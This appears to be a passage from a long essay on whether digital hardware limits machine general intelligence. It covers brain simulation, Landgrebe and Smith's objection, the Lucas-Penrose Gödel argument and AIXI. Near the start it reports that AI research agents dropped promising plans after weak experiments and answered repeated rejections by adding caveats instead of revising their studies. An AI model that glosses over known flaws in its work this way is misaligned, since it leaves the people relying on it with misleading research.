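Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Instead, the agents showed poor research judgement. They started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original authors, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments.

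One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Their own automated reviews kept rejecting their drafts, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the study. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways.

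The sample was only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these limitations, but think they hardly matter because the papers were so clearly bad. A more serious reservation about treating the results as evidence on hardware is that an impatient graduate student could make every one of these mistakes, and nothing in the agents' logs suggests that digital chips caused them.

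### Robots and learning on the job

Physical work is harder to test, and there is less evidence about it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This was real work outside a laboratory, but it was one repetitive job in a place designed for it, and one failure in every 25 attempts might be too many for some factories. The job is also far less varied than making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. When a robot does fail in the kitchen, its processor may not be responsible, since clumsy hands or poor sensors could cause the failure whatever kind of hardware controlled them.

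Another gap is learning after deployment. A new employee improves over months, whereas a language model's weights usually stay fixed after release. The model can still learn during a task by keeping notes, as Astra did when it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. But in the Standard harness those notes last for only one game, so the model does not carry experience from one game to the next as a person would.

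This limit comes from how companies build and run their models. Digital memory is rewritable, and programs can change their weights while they work. In the 2024 ARC competition, entrants had success with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights during the test. One such entry scored 53.5% on the private puzzles of the original set. The winners of the 2025 competition also used test-time training. Adjusting a network to solve puzzles is much easier than having it learn a profession over several years without losing its older skills, but both involve changing numbers in memory.

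### Closing gaps or more bounded tasks?

Optimists can point out that the gaps are closing while the hardware remains digital. The best ARC-AGI-3 score under a common set of rules rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months, and software for managing memory then closed most of the remaining gap. The later systems may have used more or faster chips, so the improvement doesn't show whether energy or money will set a limit later. But it is evidence against the idea that discrete states prevent a machine from exploring an unfamiliar situation and working out what to do.

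Newer models had appeared by late November 2026. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on AI rankings, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first overall and also listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. These rankings count blind votes by users comparing two answers, so they measure user preference rather than how well a model handles something new.

Sceptics reply that every benchmark is itself a bounded task, because somebody decided what the player can do, when the game is over and how to score it. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) questions how far results on ARC's abstract puzzles carry over to broader reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation argued in March that current models can automate a field only if they already have enough knowledge of it and get exact feedback on whether they are right. Astra's performance weakens the claim about knowledge, because the games were unfamiliar to it.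 But Astra still got a signal when it completed a level, whereas Kirgis's agents had no signal to show whether they had answered their research questions.

As the sceptics say, agents did best on games with definite endings, worse on office work with hidden complications, and worst on research that only an expert could judge. A barrier that affected only open-ended tasks might produce this pattern, but it might also arise without one, because developers can train a model much more easily on tasks that a program can score. The comparison is also uneven, since Astra is newer than the models that did the research.

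Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with stronger models. If the original authors accepted the models' work, sceptics would lose their best example. If several more generations of models beat people at every new game and still could not do publishable research, a barrier would become more plausible. Someone would still have to explain which part of research a machine with discrete states cannot do.

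## The argument from simulating the brain

Another argument for optimism does not depend on what AI systems have achieved, so it would have been as good in 1950 as it is now. It starts from the human brain, the one thing that everyone agrees has general intelligence.

1. Human brains have general intelligence.
2. Brains are physical systems.
3. A digital machine can simulate the relevant physics of a brain closely enough.
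4. A close enough simulation, with suitable senses and a body, behaves as intelligently as the brain does.
5. Therefore a digital machine can have general intelligence.

If the argument works, a digital machine could play Go, do research and run a school, because brains can do all of these. The argument doesn't show how to build such a machine or how much it would cost.

A common objection to the fourth premise is that a simulation doesn't have the effects of the real thing, since a simulated storm gets nobody wet. But a brain's output is signals to muscles, and a simulation can send signals too, just as a simulated pocket calculator really does add. The simulation might not be conscious, but that is a separate question from whether it is intelligent. Bennett (2023) argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that nobody can rate a piece of software on its own, because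 its performance depends on the hardware that runs it and on the body and surroundings it acts through. That is a good reason to mention senses and a body in the premise, but not to reject it.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise.

### The physical Church-Turing thesis

The most general reason to accept the third premise is the physical Church-Turing thesis. If a Turing machine can simulate any physical system to any desired accuracy, it can simulate a brain.

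In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, proposed a stronger principle: "every finitely realizable physical system can be perfectly simulated by a universal model computing ...". He pointed out that a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate classical physics, because classical quantities vary continuously and the machine's discrete symbols can only approximate them. He argued that a universal quantum computer could satisfy the principle. Such a computer would be faster at some tasks, but it could not compute any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine can't.

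Deutsch regarded his principle as a claim about nature, like the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, since nobody could try every possible program on a system that seemed impossible to simulate. But if a well-tested physical theory contradicted the principle, physicists would have to give it up.

In *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (2011), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini separates two versions of the thesis that people often conflate. The bold version covers everything physical systems do, while the modest version, which he defends, covers only what they can compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that a process counts as computing in this sense only if people could use it to work something out. They must be able to choose the input, read the output and repeat the process, and the output must be related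 to the input by a rule they can state independently.

There is good evidence for the modest version. Every computing machine built so far computes only what a Turing machine can. In 1980 Robin Gandy argued that this must be true of any machine made of discrete parts, provided there are limits on how small the parts can be and how fast they can work.

The modest version does little to support the simulation argument, because it applies to a brain only if the brain is a computing system, which many people dispute. The simulation argument does not need that assumption, since a program can simulate a storm even though the storm isn't a computer. It needs only the small part of the bold version that concerns brains.

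The evidence for the bold version is weaker. Copeland and Shagrir write in *Physical Computability Theses* that the known laws of physics mostly give rise to functions that a Turing machine can approximate as closely as anyone wants. The best-known exception needs contrived starting conditions, and some people think the brain exploits physics that no computer can simulate. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody yet knows whether any version of the thesis is true.

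One of their doubts about the bold version does little to weaken the argument from simulating the brain. If some events in nature are truly random, no program can reproduce an endless series of them digit for digit. But a simulated brain would only need random events with the same odds as those in a real brain, unless human intelligence somehow depends on one particular series of them.

The third premise could also be true even if the bold version is false, because the brain's chemistry does not involve black holes or the other extreme conditions where physicists are unsure of the laws. But how well people can simulate a brain in practice depends on what they know about it, which simplifications they make and how much computing power they have, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of simulations in general.

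### Replacing one neuron at a time

A 1980 thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn illustrates the argument. In it, surgeons replace the cells of a person's brain, one by one, with microchips. Each chip receives the same signals as the neuron it replaced and sends out the same signals at the same times.

After the first operation, the neighbouring neurons get exactly the signals they would have got without it, so they carry on as before. The muscles get the same signals too, so the person says and does the same things. The second operation makes no difference, for the same reason. After about 86 billion operations, chips have replaced all her neurons, and she still runs the school as well as she did before.

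The reasoning is sound if the chips are perfect. It rules out the idea that general intelligence depends on some property of the whole brain that would disappear even if every part kept affecting the others in exactly the same way.

But the experiment assumes that a suitable chip is possible, so it can't prove that one is. It still relies on the third premise, applied to a single cell instead of a whole brain. A neuron also does much more than pass on electrical pulses. It grows and prunes connections, responds to hormones, and releases chemicals that drift to cells it isn't connected to. A chip that ignored all this might seem fine for a minute but leave the patient unable to learn anything new, and reproducing it might take an enormous amount of computation.

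Even if nobody could detect the effect of replacing a single neuron with an imperfect chip, replacing all 86 billion might have a detectable effect, because the tiny errors might add up. They might also largely cancel out, as long as they were independent and did not all push in the same direction. Real neurons are unreliable too, and people think perfectly well even though many synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, often fail to pass it on.

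Philosophers have mostly used the experiment to argue about consciousness. David Chalmers thinks the patient's experience would stay the same throughout, but Searle has suggested it might fade while her behaviour continued. Even if Searle is right, the patient could still do everything she did before, which is all that general intelligence requires.

### Landgrebe and Smith's objection

The most direct attack on the third premise comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. They argue that a machine with general intelligence is nevertheless impossible, for mathematical reasons:

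1. A machine with general intelligence would have to be at least comparable in intelligence to people.
2. The only way to engineer such a machine is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
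6. Therefore a machine with general intelligence is impossible.

The fourth step depends on what Landgrebe and Smith mean by "complex". Averages are enough to predict the pressure of gas in a bottle, without following each molecule. They say that averaging over a complex system loses information that matters, and that the system's next state depends on more than its last one or two. What a woman says to her brother at dinner may depend on a quarrel they had twenty years ago. Landgrebe and Smith argue that such a system never produces data that a predictive model could fit. They give turbulence, the swirling of a fast-moving fluid, as one of the simplest examples, and say that mathematicians cannot compute its flow.

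Landgrebe and Smith stress that faster computers would not help and that the obstacle applies to every kind of AI software, including kinds that nobody has invented. They do not expect machines to match even a crow. They compare general machine intelligence to a perpetual motion machine and say that overcoming the obstacle would take a discovery more far-reaching than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus.

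They also think the machine would have to cope with the vast variety of settings in which people live. They cite a 1951 book that took about 450 pages to record one day in the life of a seven-year-old boy in Kansas, including all the places he went and what he did there.

### Rapaport's reply

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport answers that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that the task is impossible in practice with today's mathematics. Rapaport is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works.

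Rapaport separates the claim that no currently known method can model complex systems from the claim that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but nearly all their evidence is for the first. They give the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility, but offer no comparable proof for the brain. They rely partly on the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg, who thought that no suitable mathematics would ever be found. Rapaport also points out that the textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite as their main authority on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

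His other main objection is that a machine does not need a perfect model of anything. People vary a great deal in intelligence, and a machine would only have to fall within the human range. People also manage with very incomplete models of the world. For example, drivers do not predict the path of every pedestrian, and a self-driving car only has to be as safe as a human driver.

Rapaport is right that the proof is missing, but that doesn't make the third premise true, since future mathematics might not help. A better reason for doubting Landgrebe and Smith is that a simulation needs rules for the parts of a system, not an equation for the behaviour of the whole. One of their examples of mathematical impossibility is an exact formula for the motion of many bodies pulling on one another by gravity. Yet computers calculate the paths of planets and spacecraft extremely well by working out the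 forces, moving everything forward by a short time, and repeating. Engineers simulate the turbulent air around a wing in much the same way. They have to simplify the smallest swirls, but the results are good enough to help design aircraft.

The second step of Landgrebe and Smith's argument also looks weaker than it did. One section of their book is called "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail", and they thought it impossible to collect enough data to train a neural network that could respond suitably in any conversation. Large language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and nobody built them by emulating a brain. They still make mistakes that people would not, but their progress makes it hard to be confident that copying the brain is the only way to go further.

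### Weather that never happened

Landgrebe and Smith have one argument that applies even to approximate models. They say, in a sentence Rapaport quotes, that the results of approximating a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport takes this as a point about how much computation a complete model would need, but it better describes chaos, the tendency of small errors in some systems to grow very fast.

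Weather is chaotic. Suppose that the errors in a weather model double every two days, and that it starts with a temperature that is wrong by 0.1°C. After two weeks the error has doubled seven times:

0.1 × 2⁷ = 12.8°C

By then the forecast is useless. Thermometers a thousand times as accurate would delay this by only about 20 days, because the error doubles about every two days and ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand.

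Chaos would make the third premise false if a simulation had to predict exactly what the real system would do. But a weather model still produces believable weather after its forecast has diverged from the actual weather. It simulates cold fronts, thunderstorms and snow in January on dates when none of them happened. Climate scientists run such models through centuries of simulated weather.

A simulated brain would probably come to behave differently from the original. Suppose that engineers copied Anna's brain with only tiny errors. Within minutes the copy might order tea when Anna ordered coffee, and after a year the two might have different opinions and different friends. The copy would fail to predict what Anna did, but it could still be as intelligent as she is, since general intelligence does not require behaving exactly as she does. Anna herself would have acted differently if a few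 molecules in her brain had collided differently that morning.

The comparison with weather is weak in one respect, which is that thinking may need much finer tuning. Almost any roughly correct model of heated air on a spinning planet will produce storms. But if the connection strengths in a simulated brain were slightly wrong in a systematic way, the result might be a permanent seizure or no activity at all, rather than a slightly different person. Real brains constantly adjust themselves to avoid these states, and a good simulation would have to include the processes that do this. Only experiments can settle how accurate it would have to be.

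### Uses that nobody listed

In 2022 Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued on different grounds that no algorithm can have general intelligence. Organisms survive by noticing what the things around them could be good for. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open paint tins, prop up windows and scratch backs. The three argue that nobody could list all its possible uses, and that no rule leads from the known uses to the next one. They say an algorithm is limited to the categories its programmers gave it, so it cannot find a truly new use as an organism can. They add that organisms have goals of their own because they must keep themselves alive.

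No finite list of a screwdriver's uses would be complete, but a program does not have to contain one. It could represent the screwdriver as a thin steel bar of a certain length and work out whether the bar would lift a lid. A fixed set of basic elements can also be combined in unlimited ways, just as writers keep producing new novels with the same 26 letters.

The objection has even less force against a simulated brain. The program's basic categories would be things like voltages and chemical concentrations, and none would represent a doorstop, but no single neuron in a person's head represents one either. If a person thinks of using a screwdriver as a doorstop because of what her neurons do, an accurate simulation of those neurons would produce the same idea. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that no fixed set of variables is enough to describe an organism, since it grows and changes.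 But a program can add variables while it runs, just as a brain grows new connections.

Algorithms have also found uses that nobody listed. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a computer program to evolve an electronic circuit, hoping for an oscillator, which produces a regular signal. One of the circuits instead became a crude radio, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. This shows that an algorithm can exploit something in its surroundings that its programmers had not thought of. It does not answer the point about organisms having goals of their own, because people had set the goal.

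### How far brain emulation has come

Nobody has simulated a human brain, so the third premise remains untested at that scale, though researchers have made progress with smaller brains.

Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* lists three requirements for emulating a brain: recordings of its activity, a map of its wiring, and a digital model built from both. It also distinguishes emulation from simulation. An emulation has to reproduce what happens inside the brain as well as its outward behavior, so a language model does not count as one just because it can finish a sentence as a person would.

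**Fruit fly.** In October 2024 a large group of researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model. They gave each neuron a voltage *V*, which follows a rule of the form

τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *I*

Here *I* is the input from other neurons, *V*₀ is the resting voltage, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sends a pulse to the neurons it connects to, and resets.

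When Shiu's team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread through the network and set off the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The model also predicted which other neurons were involved, and most of the predictions the team tested on live flies were correct. This is impressive for such a crude rule. But the model left out the shapes of the neurons, the direct electrical links between some of them, and the chemicals that change a brain's state when the animal is hungry or frightened. It also could not learn, because its connections never changed, and it had no activity without input.

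In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and had about nine million neurons and 26 billion connections. Each neuron was far more detailed than in the fly model, with branches and electrical channels. But the researchers had no complete wiring map of any mouse's cortex, so they filled in most of the connections from statistics about different types of cell. They also left out learning, the chemicals that alter mood and alertness, and realistic input from the senses. The simulation showed that a digital machine can handle this much calculation, but it did not show a mouse's intelligence, and nobody claimed that it did.

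A map of a brain's wiring does not guarantee a working simulation. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. Almost forty years later, no simulation reproduced everything the worm does. A map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one affects the next or how this changes with experience.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) concludes that a lack of data is holding brain emulation back more than hardware or algorithms are, and that nobody has yet recorded the activity of every neuron in an animal's brain. It suggests that faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, are increasingly plausible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a person about a million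 times as many.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as inevitable but probably a few decades away. Calling it inevitable may be too confident, since nobody has yet fully emulated even a fly. A faithful emulation of a fly that learned, got hungry and looked for food would be the first serious test of whether researchers can include the physics they now leave out.

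## The claim that human thought exceeds computation

The argument from simulating the brain fails if people can do something that no computer could reproduce. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that mathematicians can, and that a theorem of logic shows this. If they are right, digital machines have a computability limit that does not apply to people.

### The halting problem

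No program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could use it to write a program that does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A perfect checker would settle Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception, so the conjecture is true if and only if this program runs forever. After more than 280 years, nobody knows whether it does, so people don't seem to have a general solution to the halting problem either.

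### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a related result, that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete. This is his first incompleteness theorem. A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further statements, both exact enough for a computer to check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and incomplete if there is some statement for which it can prove neither.

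The halting problem shows why. Suppose a formal system F proved only truths and could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops. A machine could then determine whether any program stops by running it while also checking F's possible proofs one by one. Eventually, either the program would stop or the machine would find a proof that it never does. No machine can do this for every program, so if F proves only truths, some programs run forever without F being able to prove it.

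Gödel constructed an example, a statement G about whole numbers that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F had a proof of G, F could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

This reasoning can also be carried out in F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

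The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns that the first theorem does not show that some truths can never be proved. If a formal system F cannot prove its Gödel sentence G, adding G to F's axioms creates a larger system that proves G in one line. But the larger system has an unprovable sentence of its own, and so does every consistent formal system that extends it.

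### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine.

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic works by definite rules, so its results match the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
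4. Therefore the person can do something that the machine cannot.
5. This applies to any machine, so no machine can do everything a mind can.

Lucas argues that giving the machine the missing sentence does not refute his argument, because it makes a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. The same problem arises if an engineer builds in an operation that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever. Some finite rule would have to generate them all, and the system with that rule has yet another sentence it cannot prove. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must first choose a particular machine, and Lucas then looks for something it can't do.

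Turing had already replied to this kind of objection in 1950. He accepted that each machine has questions it cannot answer, but thought nobody had shown that people are free of such limits. He noted that people often give wrong answers too. He also argued that someone who finds a question one machine cannot answer has beaten only that machine, since another might answer it correctly. In a sentence Lucas quotes, Turing wrote that there would be "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines".

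Lucas replies that he claimed only that minds are different from machines, not that they are better. To show a difference, he needs only one failure from each machine, even on a question he calls "niggling". He accepts that engineers could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and that machines will outdo people at much of it.

A machine that could run a school, do research and prove theorems would surely be as general as a person, even if it could not settle one sentence about its own program. So Lucas could be right about the mind even if digital hardware places no important limit on how general machine intelligence can become.

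### Knowing that the system is consistent

Lucas's argument also has a gap. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that F can prove this conditional itself. A mathematician has an advantage over a machine that reasons by F only if she can also tell that F is consistent.

Mathematicians are confident that some formal systems are consistent, including Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Their proofs that Peano arithmetic is consistent use assumptions that go beyond it, and a machine can use the same assumptions. For example, a program that works from the usual axioms of set theory can prove the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic.

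Lucas's argument requires people to be able to recognise the consistency of a system that captures everything they can prove. He admits that they cannot prove its consistency absolutely, but offers reasons to believe in it. When people contradict themselves, they treat it as a mistake and correct it. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, yet people are not willing to assert just anything. He also thinks we have to assume our own consistency to think at all.

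None of this shows that we are consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that we might have to assume our consistency and still be wrong. A contradiction could also go unnoticed for a long time. Mathematicians once thought it obvious that any clear description defines a set. Then Bertrand Russell asked about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. Lucas mentions this case and says we would repair arithmetic if anyone found a similar problem there. We probably would, but a machine could repair its assumptions too.

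A machine does not have to be consistent. A chip can follow its instructions perfectly while the program prints "2 + 2 = 5". The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adds unproved statements to its axioms and drops them if they lead to contradictions. Lucas replies that Gödel's method would work on the rules for adding statements. But Gödel's theorem applies to a system whose theorems a machine can list. Rogers's machine lists guesses, some of which it will later withdraw, and there may be no general way to pick out the guesses it will keep.

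### Knowing one's own program

Lucas also has to find the Gödel sentence. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected that people might be machines too complicated to write down their own Gödel sentences. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections. Even if a description of the brain needed only one number per connection, reading it at ten numbers a second would take more than 300,000 years.

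Lucas later replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. But Gödel's theorem limits only what a system can prove from its own resources. As Chalmers says, a machine with outside help could also learn, without contradiction, that its system is consistent and therefore that its Gödel sentence is true.

C. H. Whiteley made fun of Lucas's argument in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. So he can't consistently assert it, which makes it true. Everyone else can see that it is true, but nobody concludes from this that other people have a kind of mind Lucas lacks.

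### Penrose's version

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) acknowledges that Turing's theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies more directly to machines. Penrose used Turing's theorem in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), then gave a longer and more careful argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concludes that mathematicians do not find truths by following any algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that it never leads to a falsehood.

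Penrose's claim matters more than Lucas's to whether hardware limits machine intelligence, because Penrose thinks machines lack understanding, which is useful for much more than seeing that a single Gödel sentence is true.

Chalmers accepts the conclusion about algorithms but does not think it threatens AI. People might follow a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound. The algorithm might be a vast network that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no, rather than a tidy list of axioms and rules.

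Penrose (1996) finds it very implausible that mathematicians obey a rule nobody can fathom, because they convince one another with ideas they can all understand. He also doesn't see how natural selection could have produced an algorithm good enough for advanced set theory, since our ancestors' survival never depended on that. He thinks evolution favoured a general ability to understand, which happens to work for set theory as well.

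But if a general ability can extend from hunting to set theory, it could do so whether or not it is computational. A process can also be too hard to analyse even when its results are easy to check. For example, nobody can tell from a large neural network's weights whether it will always reason correctly, but a student can check a short proof that it writes.

#### Mistakes in mathematics

Other critics pointed out that mathematicians make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error for eleven years. Penrose replies that such errors are correctable, and that he is concerned with what mathematicians can establish in principle. He warns that all of science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound.

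A contradiction in human reasoning seems unlikely to make all of it unreliable. When Russell found a contradiction in set theory, engineers' calculations still worked. People's reasoning could likewise be reliable for everything engineers do and still go wrong on strange questions about infinite sets or about itself.

#### The new argument

Penrose complained that almost all his critics had missed the central argument of his 1994 book. In simplified form, a mathematician reasons as follows:

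1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. My reasoning is sound, so F is sound. F′, which is F plus the statement "F captures my reasoning", is sound too.
3. Therefore the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But I have just established it using only my own reasoning and the supposition, which is all that F′ contains.
6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture my reasoning.

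This argument is cleverer than Lucas's because the mathematician can infer F's consistency from her confidence in her own reasoning, without having to examine F.

Chalmers thinks the contradiction in Penrose's argument comes from the reasoner's certainty that she is sound. Suppose someone is completely certain of her own soundness and considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence." If she believed it, it would be false. She is certain that she is sound, so she concludes that she doesn't believe it. But that is what the sentence claims, so she now believes it and has contradicted herself. Chalmers gives a formal version of this argument that doesn't assume she is a computer. The contradiction in Penrose's argument is therefore no reason to reject the idea that the formal system F captures her reasoning, because her certainty would have led to a contradiction anyway.

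Penrose replies that the problem disappears if the reasoner may assert only statements of the form "this computation never stops". He imagines a system that asserts every true statement of this form and no false ones. Such a system could trust its own assertions without contradiction, because the sentence that causes the problem, which is about the system's own beliefs, is not of that form.

Penrose is right about the imaginary system, but that system solves the halting problem, which no computer can do. The restriction doesn't help a reasoner that is a computer. For such a reasoner, "I am consistent" means that a search through its own theorems for a contradiction will never stop, which is a statement of the permitted kind. So Penrose still has to show that people are like his imaginary system. He can't take their certainty about their own soundness as given, because his critics doubt it.

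In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could solve. He believed that the mind surpasses machines but did not think he could prove it. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives a formal framework in which logicians can prove Gödel's either-or statement. Koellner reports that the arguments of Lucas and the early Penrose fail, and that no argument can establish the mind's superiority from the principles in his framework. He leaves Penrose's 1994 argument to a second paper.

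### Why Penrose needs new physics

Penrose believes that the mind depends on the physical brain. If a computer could simulate everything in the brain, it could also simulate a mathematician at work. So he has to deny the physical Church-Turing thesis and find some process in the brain that no computer can simulate.

Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't supply one. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states. A computer can calculate how the combination changes, as accurately as anyone wants, though it may take extremely long. When someone measures the system, one of the states occurs at random, and a computer can calculate the odds. Random events would not help anyone to recognise mathematical truths. (Quantum effects might make a brain faster, but that is a different claim.)

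Penrose therefore proposes a new theory that would combine quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. Under this theory, a superposition becomes unstable once its states differ enough in how their mass is arranged, and it then collapses into one of them. He suggests that the outcome is neither random nor computable. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, where it might alter the connections between thousands of neurons at once.

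Penrose acknowledges that nobody has this theory yet. He has independent reasons for thinking that quantum mechanics is incomplete, and many physicists agree that it doesn't fit well with gravity. But he calls his reasons for expecting the new theory to be non-computable "far from conclusive". The related proposals he discusses from other physicists involve only random choices.

The biology behind Penrose's scheme is also doubtful. The physicist Stanley Klein objected that the brain is too warm, and its proteins too floppy, for quantum states to survive easily. Penrose accepts that his scheme faces a fundamental problem in keeping such states going in microtubules and getting them across the gaps between neurons.

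Penrose's own logic makes the problem harder, because Gödel-style reasoning also works against a machine with an "oracle", a part that answers every halting question about ordinary programs, and against machines with still more powerful oracles. Penrose accepts that the physics of understanding would have to go beyond all of these. It seems much simpler to doubt that people have the perfect mathematical insight that leads to this conclusion.

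If Penrose were right, digital hardware would face a barrier that no faster chip or better program could remove. Engineers might still be able to build intelligent machines that used the new physics, but those machines would not be digital.

### Proofs written by machines

Computers can follow Gödel's reasoning. A program checked a full proof of his first incompleteness theorem in 1986. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 by writing proofs, and by 2026 such systems were proving new results. Some of these proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a simple program check every step.

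These proofs are evidence against the idea that finding a clever proof takes non-computable insight. They also count a little against Penrose's wider view. In 1996 he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could talk as fluently and intelligently as the imaginary robot mathematician in his book. Language models now discuss Gödel's theorem quite fluently. Penrose also thought that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose a machine's lack of understanding, and he could still cite the odd mistakes these models make as some support for that.

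No number of machine-written proofs could refute the Lucas-Penrose argument, because Lucas always accepted that machines can produce proofs in formal systems such as Lean. He argued that each consistent machine has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove but that a human can see is true.

### AIXI

AIXI, the theoretical learner with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, also cannot run on any digital machine. Before each action, it considers every program that could have produced what it has observed. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more, and uses them all to predict which action will lead to the most reward. Some programs will run forever without producing a next observation, and no machine can always tell these from programs that are merely slow. This is another instance of the halting problem.

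The measure itself is incomputable for a similar reason. It depends on the length of the shortest program that describes each environment. Suppose a program could work out this length for any string of digits. A slightly longer program could use it to search for the first string whose shortest description is over a million bits, and print that string. That program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

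People don't weigh every possible explanation as AIXI does, either. Someone who hears a crash in the kitchen thinks only of the cat, a badly stacked shelf and perhaps a burglar.

Machines can approximate AIXI, though this usually takes an absurd amount of computation. Marcus Hutter described a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and runs each for a limited time. With a length limit of 100 bits, it might have to run about 10^30 programs before every action. Joel Veness and colleagues later built an approximation that needs much less computation, and it learned to play noughts and crosses, a very simple kind of poker and a cut-down version of Pac-Man.

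In principle, a digital machine can get as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. The total reward in each environment is limited, so almost all of the score comes from a finite number of environments and steps. A computer program could consist of a table of AIXI's choices for those steps. Nobody could work out what to put in the table or find room to store it, but because such a program is possible in principle, AIXI's incomputability doesn't set a limit on digital machines that people could exceed.

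## Digital numbers and continuous quantities

A digital machine can represent a chess position or a formal proof exactly, because both consist of discrete pieces. Lengths, temperatures and the voltages in a nerve cell vary continuously, so a digital machine can only approximate most of their values. People who doubt that such a machine could match a brain sometimes point to this difference. Mathematicians have proved that no digital machine can solve certain problems about continuous quantities, even approximately, which gives the doubt some support.

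### How a computer handles a real number

Most programs store a number in 64 bits, which is enough for about 16 significant digits. They have to round anything longer, including one third. This is accurate enough for most purposes, though rounding errors can build up over a long calculation.

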